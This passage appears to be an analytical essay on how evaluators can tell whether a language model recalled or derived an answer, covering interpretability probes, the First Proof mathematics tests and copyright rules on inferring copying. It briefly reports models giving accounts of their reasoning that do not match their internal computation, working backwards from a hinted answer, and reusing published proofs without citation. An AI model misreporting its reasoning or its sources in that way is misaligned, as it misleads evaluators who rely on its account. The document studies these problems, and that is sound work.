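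It is also unclear what the direction represents, because factual questions and maths problems differ in subject and vocabulary. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) examined this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using 200 factual questions and 200 maths problems of similar length. A single direction in the activations separated the two kinds with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 96%. Much of what the direction picks up could therefore be the topic.

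Some of the mathematical problems came from MATH-500, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues had found that a larger Qwen model could complete more than half of that set from memory. If Qwen3-0.6B had also memorized an answer, the problem would still have counted as reasoning. Distinguishing factual questions from mathematical ones is a different task from determining whether a model recalled a given answer or worked it out, and neither study attempted the latter.

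Nabi also tested whether the direction stays the same after further training, using a public version of the model that had undergone reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A direction fitted to that version still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but its cosine similarity to the old direction averaged 0.45 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. An evaluator who calibrates a probe on one version of a model would therefore have to recalibrate it for the next. Nabi made no interventions, and notes that any claim about causes would need them.

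### Confidence from layer to layer

Another approach is to follow the answer as it forms. The *logit lens* applies a model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer, which roughly shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. *MemLens* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used it to track the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 at the point where a model begins its answer to a math problem.

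They expected a memorized answer to appear in the early layers with high confidence. On average, one digit came to dominate within the first ten layers on contaminated problems, while confidence grew more gradually on clean ones. But they found the expectation "an oversimplification", because several digits often remained likely candidates even on new problems, so they trained a small neural network to classify the whole pattern across layers.

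The table gives the percentage of problems flagged as memorized for Qwen2.5-7B. The completion test flags a problem if the model's output exactly matches the reference answer.

| Version of the problem | MemLens, contaminated | MemLens, clean | Completion test, contaminated | Completion test, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6 | 5.6 | 100.0 | 11.6 |
| Rephrased | 63.1 | 2.2 | 16.7 | 3.7 |
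| Small changes to the wording | 60.1 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 |
| Translated into French | 20.0 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 2.6 |

MemLens holds up much better than the completion test when the wording changes. But the first row shows 100% because He and colleagues selected as contaminated only problems where the model's output matched the reference answer. On the same test, the model matched the answer for only 11.6% of the clean problems. The detector may therefore have partly learned to distinguish problems the model can answer from those it can't. A fairer comparison would use new problems that the model answers correctly.

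Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern. The contaminated problems came from AIME contests since 1983 and from MATH-500, and the clean ones mostly from other, newer sets. A model may settle early on the answer to an easy problem it has never seen. When He and colleagues applied the detector to the mathematics questions in MMLU, it flagged 94.9% of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 points higher on those than on the rest. They take this as a sign that much of the model's success comes from recall, but we would expect the same result if the detector flagged easy questions.

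One of their examples has a similar weakness. Given only the words "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", a model answered 72 and explained why. They consider this unlikely to be genuine reasoning, but the keywords are enough to solve the problem, since 360 / 5 = 72. The model also gave 60 degrees for a hexagon and 80 for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides, which suggests it was applying the formula.

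Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning a model on solutions to problems that had been new to it. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 17.8% to as much as 78.5%, and the share that the unchanged detector flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%. Exposure clearly affected the measurement, though the detector still missed more than half of the problems. Fine-tuning can also improve general skill, as it did with the Knights and Knaves puzzles, so it would help to know how often the detector flagged similar problems that the model was not fine-tuned on.

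### Memorized answers that pass through the calculation

*Reason to Rote* provides firmer ground truth, because its small models learned some answers that no calculation could produce. The researchers trained one model on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. In each wrong answer, they changed every digit of the true sum. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the training data might give 7143 instead of 5485, so a model that answers 7143 must have memorized it.

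Early in training, the model gave the correct sums even for these problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. Later it learned the wrong answers almost perfectly, but it still calculated the sums. Just before the final layer, the logit lens found the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. After the final layer, it found the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorized one about 100% of the time.

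The model had therefore partly worked out the right answer but then output the memorized one. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on probes. A memorized answer from a real published solution is normally correct, so a probe could find a correct calculation in a model that then outputs the answer from memory.

The timing also differs from that in *MemLens*, where signs of memorization appeared early. One possible reason is that a memorized wrong answer has to override a calculation, while a correct one doesn't. Model size may also matter, since this model had only four layers and those in *MemLens* were much larger. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't treat early or late confidence as a general sign of retrieval.

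A second task shows that some interventions can also mislead. Models learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, a model must identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then find Drew's crush, Helen. A model that has memorized a wrong name for this question doesn't need to identify Drew. Yet when the researchers erased information about the intermediate person, the memorized names also became substantially less likely, though the drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions. So a model may have retrieved an answer even if erasing an intermediate step makes that answer less likely.

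The researchers could isolate the memory more cleanly because they had saved a copy of the addition model from before it memorized the wrong answers. On 3536 + 4028, one neuron's activation had dropped from 2.07 in the earlier copy to 0.18 in the later model, which helped the later model output the memorized 6108 instead of the correct 7564. When they put the earlier copy's activations into the later model's upper layers, the later model mostly failed to recall the wrong answers, while its performance on new sums hardly changed. Developers who save copies of a model throughout its training could try the same with a real solution it was trained on.

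### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

If recall and reasoning used different parts of a model, an evaluator could disable one part and see which answers the model still got right. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) tried this with 60 questions, half recall and half reasoning. A recall question might ask for the capital of France. A reasoning question might state that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then ask which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning questions were puzzles about unfamiliar languages.

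The researchers identified the layers, attention heads (which move information between tokens) and neurons that were more active on either recall or reasoning questions, then disabled each group. Disabling the recall components reduced accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning components reduced accuracy by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning. Disabling the same number of random components reduced both by 2%.

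This double contrast is neat, but it rests on 30 questions of each type, so a drop of 15% is only four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the paper describes experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and lists the other families as future work. Its summary, that early layers recall and deeper ones reason, fits its results poorly. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25. The two types of question also had different answers and content, so the experiment did not test one answer that a model could reach by either route.

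In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Goodfire found the parts to remove without labeling any questions. They measured the curvature of the loss using K-FAC, one of the approximations behind influence estimates. If many kinds of text depend on a direction in the weights, changing the weights along it raises the loss across the data, so its average curvature is high. A direction that stores one passage has low average curvature because changing it has little effect on other text.

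The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, compared with 3.4% afterwards. For famous quotations, which they had not used to choose their settings, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different tasks.

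| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The result for arithmetic is the hardest to interpret. In one problem, the model has to add up the sheep in Seattle (20), Charleston (80) and Toulouse (160). The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, including both multiplications, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need specialized machinery that little else uses. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so when the edit makes a model lose a correct answer, the original model hadn't necessarily recalled it.

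An answer that survives the edit may still have been recalled. The edit hardly affected some common types of fact, such as the largest city in a country, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78%. The model must recall both kinds of fact, so recall of well-known facts can survive the edit. Recall of a solution that hundreds of websites have copied might survive too.

The paper's example of improved logic after the edit shows how judging by accuracy can mislead. The original model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as True, and the edited model correctly answered False. But the edited model repeated the original's mistake of evaluating "False or not (True)" as True. It got the right answer only because it joined the two parts with "and" instead of "or".

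### Tracing one two-step answer

The interventions so far mostly show whether performance falls. It is more informative to change an intermediate step and predict the new answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude correctly continued with "Austin". As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out, Claude might have seen that exact question and answer in training.

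To trace the answer, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million *features*, each of which tends to be active for a recognizable concept such as Texas. They drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features contributed to each other and to the output. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin".

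Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Claude to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

A stored link from the question to "Austin" wouldn't produce "Sacramento", so the swap is strong evidence that Claude was using the step about the state. It is better evidence than a fall in the probability of "Austin" would have been, since *Reason to Rote* found such falls for memorized answers too. But Lindsey and colleagues also report that the two-step route "coexists alongside" a shortcut. The swap shows that the two-step route could determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed to the original "Austin". Both steps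 also rely on recalled facts, so Claude derived only the connection between them.

The method has been practical only for short answers. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes rather than a representative sample. Anthropic says that understanding the result for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

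### Cutting the written reasoning short

A model's written reasoning may not describe what happened inside it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. In another Anthropic example, Claude received a hint about the answer to a difficult calculation and worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer. A model that recalls an answer could work backwards from it in the same way.

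One way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to interrupt it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* did this with three open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models first wrote complete solutions to 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The researchers then gave the model only the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of each solution and made it answer immediately.

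With no written reasoning, accuracy was about 20% in languages such as English, French and Chinese. As the researchers revealed more of the reasoning, the models got many more answers right before those answers appeared in the visible text. This was rare on AIME problems. A score that rewards these early correct answers was 0.53 on the school problems and 0.06 on AIME for the largest model in English.

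If a model can give the right answer before it writes anything, it may have recalled the answer or calculated it silently. To tell which, the researchers edited the school problems that a model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They either changed one number, which should change the answer, or paraphrased the text. These are the results for the largest model in three languages.

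| Language | Old answer after a number changed, no reasoning | Old answer after a number changed, with reasoning | Correct after a paraphrase, no reasoning | Correct after a paraphrase, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Chinese | 28% | 19% | 91% | 96% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

The study concludes that the models memorized some answers but mostly calculated them. The rates of old answers overstate how much the models relied on memory, because about 10% of the edited questions had the same answer as before. The rates also allow for ten attempts at each question, which gives an old answer more chances to appear. The models may also have repeated some old answers because they misread the edited questions. The smallest model gave the old answer to 52% of the edited questions in Swahili but 31% in English, perhaps because it was more likely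 to miss the change in a language it handles badly.

These models' success on the edited versions shows that they can do some school mathematics silently, which makes silent calculation a plausible explanation for their instant answers. But as with other altered problems, it doesn't show how a model answered the originals.

That explanation is less plausible for harder problems. If a model answers one AIME problem instantly but needs pages of reasoning for new problems of the same difficulty, recall becomes much more likely. The comparison is essential because some models reach answers quickly in general. Nemotron-32B, which had more reinforcement learning than the other models, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and spent the rest checking it.

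### What a convincing test on one answer would need

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a model reached 408 for 17 × 24, and has found signs of both a stored answer and the intermediate result 68 in the model's activations. The most useful interventions are those that should produce different answers depending on which route the model used.

| Intervention while the model answers | If it is retrieving 408 | If it is deriving 408 |
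|---|---|---|
| Replace 68 with 78 | The answer stays at 408 or becomes unpredictable | The answer becomes 418 |
| Suppress the stored answer | The answer changes, unless the model calculates it instead | The answer stays at 408 |

The first intervention is more informative, because a model that loses its memory of the answer may work it out instead. The first intervention also leaves the stored answer in place, so the model stays close to its original state during the test. If the result is sometimes 408 and sometimes 418, both routes are probably contributing.

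To learn how reliable these tests are, the evaluator would then need answers whose route is already known. One way to get them is to train many copies of a model, planting solutions to a random selection of problems in each copy's training data. For every problem, some copies would have seen the solution and others would not, so a detector couldn't succeed merely because the planted problems were easier. The experiment by He and colleagues was a step towards this, but it compared exposed models with an unexposed one. When exposure is certain, a detector must determine whether an exposed model retrieved its answer or derived it.

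Two kinds of planted answer would help to identify retrieval:

- *Correct answers to problems that the unexposed copies never solve.* If an exposed copy has seen only the bare answer, with no method to learn from, and gives that answer, it has almost certainly retrieved it. These problems are hard, however, so a detector might learn to recognize difficulty.
- *Wrong answers to problems that the unexposed copies usually solve.* Here the planted answer is itself the sign of retrieval, provided it isn't a common mistake. But a detector might learn to recognize the conflict with the correct calculation, which wouldn't arise with a real published solution.

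A detector trained on one kind that still worked on the other would be much more convincing. It would also need examples of exposed copies deriving the answer. Copies that give the correct answer despite a planted wrong one could supply some.

With enough such cases, the evaluator could measure how often a test indicates retrieval when the model recalled the answer and when it worked the answer out, and then calculate the likelihood ratio for a new case. The planted solutions should resemble the real one in length and number of copies. They should go into the original training data as well as the fine-tuning data, because the model may store solutions from the two stages differently.

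For a long proof, the evaluator would also have to decide where to intervene. If the difficulty lies in one unusual construction, the evaluator would need to look at the point where the model first selects it, which may come before the model starts writing the proof.

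## Telltale details in the answer: evidence from research mathematics

Most outside evaluators can't experiment on a model's internals, but they can compare its answer with the published solution. Some resemblances come from the problem itself, as with the encoding detectors. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, the solver supposes that √2 = a/b and arrives at a² = 2b². That step appears whether the solver remembered the proof or worked it out. But nothing in the problem leads a solver to call the two numbers K and W. If a published proof and a model's proof both use those letters, the model probably got them from the published one.

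Suppose a published proof labels four line segments T, B, D and H. To use invented rates, perhaps one independent solver in three would choose both T and B, since they could stand for top and bottom, one in ten would choose D, and one in ten would choose H. If these choices are unrelated, an independent solver will match all four labels about once in 300 times. If half of the solvers who work from the published proof keep its labels, they are 150 times as likely as independent solvers to produce a full match. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence, favouring independent work by only about two to one, because anyone who copies a proof can change the labels.

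A shared mistake can be just as revealing, but only if few people would make it on their own. Courts accept shared errors as evidence of copying.

### Schwartz's labels

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the First Proof project's June 2026 test of four AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. At least two experts refereed each answer.

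Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, which is closely related to a theorem Schwartz published in 2025. A paper Möbius band is made by twisting a strip of paper and joining its ends. Schwartz proved that a smooth band that doesn't pass through itself needs a strip more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Problem 2 replaces the paper with triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others, and the task is to prove that √3 is still the limit. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a system would have to find its own proof or translate the published one. A good graduate student who knew the 2025 paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years. Schwartz promised to be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble the published proof.

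Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof:

- *ProofCouncil* followed the paper line by line in places. It reused the terms "bends" and "T-patterns" and the labels B, T, D and H, and never cited the paper.
- *The UCLA Moonshot Harness* used the same four labels. It cited two much older authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz.
- *ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* cited Schwartz as background for the second half of its proof, without acknowledging that the first half followed the paper closely.

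A system is very unlikely to produce the same labels, unusual terms and sequence of sentences by chance. Schwartz had also named the paper before the test, so the referees didn't find the match by searching thousands of papers for a coincidence. The labels could have reached the systems through another document that explains Schwartz's proof, but the proof itself is almost certainly the source of the argument. The three solutions aren't independent evidence of this, because all three systems relied mainly or entirely on GPT-5.5 Pro.

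Schwartz's theorem doesn't cover maps that stretch the triangles. A fourth system, Princeton's Momus, applied it directly anyway, and the referees rejected its solution. The other three had to adapt each step to the new maps. ProofCouncil also had to show that bands can get arbitrarily close to the limit. Its construction from six triangles surprised the referees, so it may be ProofCouncil's own, even though the adapted argument was borrowed.

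### Turetsky's technique

The evidence in Problem 1 is weaker. The problem, from computability theory, concerns the automorphisms, or symmetries, of infinite structures. The UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave similar correct proofs, and the referees complained that neither cited Dan Turetsky or later papers that use Turetsky's technique. One referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had known Turetsky's work, partly because the title of one of the papers, *Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure*, shares keywords with the problem.

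The shared keywords show that a system could easily have found the paper or associated it with the problem, but not that it did, because the keywords were in the problem from the start. The similar technique is better evidence, but a technique can suit a problem so well that several people think of it. Another referee said an expert who knew this literature could solve the problem in a few hours.

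First Proof provides a check on how often this happens, because the contributors kept their solutions private. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 1 used ideas very similar to those in the contributors' solution, which it couldn't have read unless it had leaked. In Problem 6, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro followed the same general strategy as an unpublished proof. Two mathematicians had spent four to five months on that proof and considered it rather novel. A similar strategy can therefore arise without copying, though the model and the mathematicians may have learned from the same earlier papers. The summaries of the referees' reports mention no shared labels in either case.

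Even if the systems used Turetsky's work, they would still have derived the answer, because they probably took only a method from it. The screening found no published solution to the problem. In Problem 2, by contrast, the systems took the central argument of a proof.

### Mistakes and symbols that AI solutions share

AI solutions also resemble each other, which can make a shared detail look more significant than it is. In Problem 3, the UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on the same kinds of lemma, one comparing weighted sums with averages and the other estimating a probability. Both attributed the lemmas to papers that don't contain them. The same error from two students would suggest copying, but both systems used the same model, which probably made the same mistake twice.

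Similarly, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both wrote Hₙ for the Hilbert series in Problem 9, which the referees called nonstandard notation. But H is an obvious abbreviation for Hilbert, and the two systems also share a model.

Different models can also make the same mistake. In the project's first batch, described in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), some AI proofs for Problem 7 assumed that a number called the Euler characteristic always doubles when one space covers another twice. This can fail for infinite spaces. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia made the same mistake with one of the two versions of Gemini it ran on. A solver can overlook an exception like this without copying anyone.

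A suspicious detail therefore needs a baseline, as memorized text does. An evaluator can give the model similar problems and record its usual notation. If the model normally labels segments like Schwartz's differently, the match with the paper is stronger evidence of recall.

### Memory or a document read during the test

A shared detail can identify a source without showing when the model encountered it. In the second batch, the systems could download papers during the test. If ProofCouncil opened Schwartz's paper then, the labels are not evidence of what its models had stored in their weights. The organizers published the systems' logs, so an evaluator can look for signs that a system opened the paper. If ProofCouncil had no access to the paper during the test, the labels would be strong evidence of memory.

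The same question arises in the third batch, from October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean ran with web search on. Each solved more problems than the other two systems, Anthropic's Siege, which solved three, and the open-weight Humanize, which solved none. Those two also used different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much searching helped.

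A telltale detail in a model's proof can also come from a person. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff gave its internal models expert feedback for the first batch. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. A resemblance to a published proof could therefore reflect what an expert suggested or preferred.

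The referees in the third batch scored attribution separately from correctness. First Proof reports that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 of ProofCouncil's. These figures matter for academic credit but are weak evidence about retrieval, because a system may fail to cite a paper either because it has never seen it or because it copied from it without acknowledgment. A citation does at least show that the system was aware of the paper.

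### Exposure in the first batch

The first batch, in February 2026, shows that having a solution online doesn't guarantee success. Problem 1, from Martin Hairer, was about how a probability distribution from quantum field theory behaves when shifted. Hairer had overlooked a short sketch of the proof on his own website, and an archive had kept a copy, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

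The organizers tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. In one answer, ChatGPT quoted Hairer's note and said wrongly that it contained a detailed proof. ChatGPT had clearly found or remembered the note, but the note left out most of the proof and ChatGPT couldn't supply the missing part. In other attempts, a model started from a false statement about the distribution and reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer. Aletheia, which solved six of the ten problems according to most of the experts consulted, returned no solution to this one.

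The models did solve Problem 9, for which Howlett says a nearly identical proof already existed. The problem asks for equations that test whether an array of scaling factors splits into a simple product. Its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published a closely related theorem in 2024, for arrays with three indices instead of four. The best AI answer used the same equations as Kileel's new solution but gave a different proof that they work. The model had been told not to search the web, though it could still have remembered the 2024 paper. Kileel compared the answer with his unpublished solution, so his comparison doesn't show how closely the answer followed the published proof.

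Problem 10, contributed by Tamara Kolda, asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI solution was faster than Kolda's because it used an idea that Kolda found obvious in hindsight. Kolda then searched for the idea and found it in an older paper that the model hadn't cited. The model may have remembered that paper, but it could also have worked the idea out, since a good way to save computation isn't an arbitrary choice. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia and two people working with Gemini 3 Deep Think also reached the best possible theoretical speed on this problem.

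### When the proof differs from the known one

A proof unlike the published one is evidence against copying. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro helped Neel Somani solve Erdős Problem 281, from number theory. Earlier proofs existed and may have influenced the model, but Terence Tao judged the new one "rather different", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Comparing proofs like this is more informative than just finding an earlier solution. A few weeks before, two young enthusiasts had announced an AI proof of Erdős Problem 333, and learned within hours that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts the episode but doesn't compare the two proofs, so we can't tell from it whether the model recalled Erdős's argument.

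A proof that differs from the known one is stronger evidence that the model worked it out if the difference is large. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested an AI prover on seL4, the core of an operating system, which people had already proved correct in a form that computers can check. Of the prover's 341 successful proofs, 93.55% differed from the human ones, and the paper concludes that the model doesn't reproduce existing proofs. But a copied proof with one step changed could also count as different. The remaining 22 or so proofs aren't necessarily copies, because the proofs used about six methods and references on average, and two people could easily write the same short proof.

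Li, Zhou and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026). They had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, a text so widely available that the models had almost certainly seen its proofs. For each proposition, they gave the model the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates and earlier propositions it could use. They then compared the models' proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

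The overlap between two proofs is the number of sources cited in both divided by the number cited in either. If one proof cites three sources and the other five, and two are the same, the overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. Proofs from three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average overlap of about 0.68 with each other but 0.37 with Heath. Much of the gap came from the level of detail, since the AI proofs more often cited definitions and postulates that Heath left implicit. An AI judge sorted the proofs by route, and human experts checked the Opus runs.

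| Model | Same citations as Heath | Same route, different detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 4.6% | 68.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% |

All three models therefore followed Heath's route in most cases, despite the low overlap in citations. This doesn't show that they remembered it. Euclid arranged the propositions so that later ones build on earlier ones, and the list of permitted sources gave the models that arrangement. Easy propositions also leave little choice of route. The share of Opus's proofs that took a different route from Heath's rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. A shared route is weak evidence of recall when a problem has only one natural solution, and stronger evidence when it has many.

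Some of the different routes were also closer to Heath's than they seemed. In those proofs, Heath's proof depended indirectly on about half of the sources that only Opus cited. Opus often cited earlier results where Heath cited a later theorem built on them. A model could produce such a proof by working from first principles or by expanding a proof it remembered.

Proposition 5.18, about ratios, is a clearer case. Heath's proof assumes the opposite of the conclusion, derives a contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. The AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion and shares no citations with Heath's. The AI proof is very unlikely to be a disguised copy of Heath's, but it could resemble a proof in some other textbook. Li and colleagues note that they compared the models' proofs with only one human version of each.

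Problem 5 in First Proof's second batch shows how hard it is to rule out every possible source of an answer. The problem is whether a heat equation with random noise and an infinitely concentrated push wherever the temperature is zero can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The contributors thought the push was too irregular for the classical methods, and took four to five weeks to prove, using newer methods, that there is at most one. ProofCouncil found an estimate that made a classical method work, and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

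The referees, who knew the field, considered ProofCouncil's solution novel and did not trace it to a published proof, which is evidence against copying. But its main ingredients were already in the literature. The estimate relies on a lemma by Khoa Lê, who had co-written a paper cited in the problem, and the rest follows a standard route. The solution also differs from the contributors' proof, but that isn't evidence against copying, because the contributors' proof was unpublished and ProofCouncil couldn't have copied it.

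A model that combines a lemma from one paper with a method from another will produce a proof that matches neither. Comparing the proof with each paper separately would make it look independent, even if the model recalled every part. As Daniel Litt told Howlett, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." To judge how much of the proof the model worked out, an evaluator would have to identify the sources of its parts and assess how hard it was to see that they fit together.

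## What copyright law infers from access

Courts often have to decide without direct evidence whether a composer or writer copied an earlier work. They usually start with *access*, meaning a reasonable opportunity to have seen or heard that work. Access is the legal counterpart of a model's exposure to a solution. American judges have disagreed for decades about how much it proves. Some of their answers can help us judge whether a model recalled a solution, though others make sense only given the purpose of copyright.

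### Copying in fact and unlawful copying

In the 1940s the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarizing several of his songs, which Porter swore he had never heard. Some had sold many copies, but others were unpublished. To explain how Porter could have heard the unpublished ones, Arnstein said that Porter's "stooges" had followed him and that someone had ransacked his room. The trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court sent it to a jury, which found for Porter. Lawyers remember the case for the appeals court's account of how to infer copying.

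The Second Circuit said in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946) that a plaintiff without direct evidence of copying must show both access and similarity, and that how much similarity is needed depends on whether there is any evidence of access.

| Evidence of access | Similarity | What a court may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | None | No copying |
| Some | Some | Copying, if the similarities are enough to suggest it |
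| None | Striking | Copying, if the similarities rule out independent work |

The plaintiff must prove both that the defendant copied and that the defendant took enough protected material to make the copying unlawful. According to GW Law's notes on music cases, the court let experts testify about whether the defendant had copied but left ordinary listeners to decide whether the copying was unlawful. Lawyers now call a similarity *probative* if it suggests copying and *substantial* if it makes the copying unlawful.

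Copying doesn't always infringe copyright. In Feist v. Rural, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, a telephone company had planted four fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers, and all four turned up in a rival's directory. The rival had plainly copied, but it won, because names and numbers in alphabetical order aren't original enough for copyright to protect. An evaluator who suspects retrieval only needs to know whether the model copied, and four invented names would be enough to show that, even if they were trivial.

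A resemblance can also be too ordinary to prove copying. In the Second Circuit's *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co.* (1946), a composer sued over a film song with a passage nearly identical to one in his own song. He lost because the court thought the sequence of notes too common to rule out coincidence.

### How striking a similarity has to be

Ronald Selle wrote a song called "Let It End" in 1975, performed it a few times around Chicago and sent it to 11 music companies. He sued the Bee Gees after they released "How Deep Is Your Love". Selle's expert compared the first eight bars of the two songs and found that 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's matched notes in the Bee Gees' song in pitch and position. At the trial, Maurice Gibb of the Bee Gees mistook Selle's melody for his own. Charles Cronin comments that this mistake confirmed that the melodies were alike but did not show whether the Bee Gees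 had ever had access to Selle's.

The jury found for Selle, but the judge overturned its verdict, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the judge's decision in *Selle v. Gibb* (1984). Selle had not shown how the Bee Gees could have heard his song or refuted several witnesses' testimony about how the Bee Gees wrote their own. The court held that even when two works are strikingly similar, the plaintiff needs some evidence that the defendant could have had access to the earlier one.

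The court also found the expert's count of notes incomplete. Popular songs are short and build on simple repeated themes, so it wanted evidence of how complex or unusual the shared passages were. It said that similarities such as an unexpected break in the rhythm, or an apparent error that the second composer repeats, would be stronger evidence. Differences can also look suspicious if their only purpose seems to be to hide a resemblance.

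Selle lacked evidence of access, but an evaluator who knows that the solution was in the training data already has it. The evaluator would still have to show what the similarity means. A match of 24 notes out of 34 is hard to interpret without a count of matches between songs whose composers never heard each other's work, just as a plagiarism detector's score is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated programs.

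### Independent creation and unconscious copying

Copyright, unlike patent law, allows two people to own the same thing if each made it independently. In Feist, the Supreme Court gives the example of two poets who know nothing of each other and compose identical poems, both of which are original. A defendant who proves independent creation therefore has a complete defense, however close the resemblance. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses the Feist example as an epigraph.

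Independent creation is much harder to prove when the defendant knew the earlier work, because a sincere memory of having made something up isn't enough. In Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs (1976), a New York court decided that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. Both songs repeat one short phrase four times and then repeat a second one. Each phrase was common, but the judge considered the pattern highly unusual, and both songs had the same grace note at the same point in the repetitions of the second phrase.

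Harrison described working the song out with other musicians. The judge accepted that Harrison had not copied deliberately, but concluded that he had settled on those notes because he unconsciously remembered that they worked. Under copyright law, this was still infringement.

The judge could not examine Harrison's memory, so he based his finding on Harrison's access to a famous song and on the details the two songs shared. Harrison's honest account of writing his song counted for little against this evidence. A language model's written reasoning deserves similar caution. An evaluator with the model's weights is better placed than the judge was, because they can at least test whether the model can recite the earlier work.

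### The inverse ratio rule

If access and similarity both count towards copying, more of one could plausibly make up for less of the other. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, turned this idea into the *inverse ratio rule*. According to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, a plaintiff with strong evidence of access could succeed under this rule with weaker evidence of substantial similarity.

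Part of the rule is sound. Suppose a court finds copying whenever it is more likely than not. Access determines the odds of copying before anyone compares the songs, and the similarity between them must then raise those odds above even. The odds in this table are invented.

| Access to the earlier song | Odds of copying before comparison | Likelihood ratio needed from the similarity |
|---|---|---|
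| A few performances in another city | 1 to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| A national hit | 1 to 50 | More than 50 |
| A demo tape found in the defendant's desk | 1 to 5 | More than 5 |

A resemblance that occurs 100 times as often with copying as without it would be enough in the second and third cases but not in the first. Applied to copying in fact, the inverse ratio rule therefore means only that the starting odds matter.

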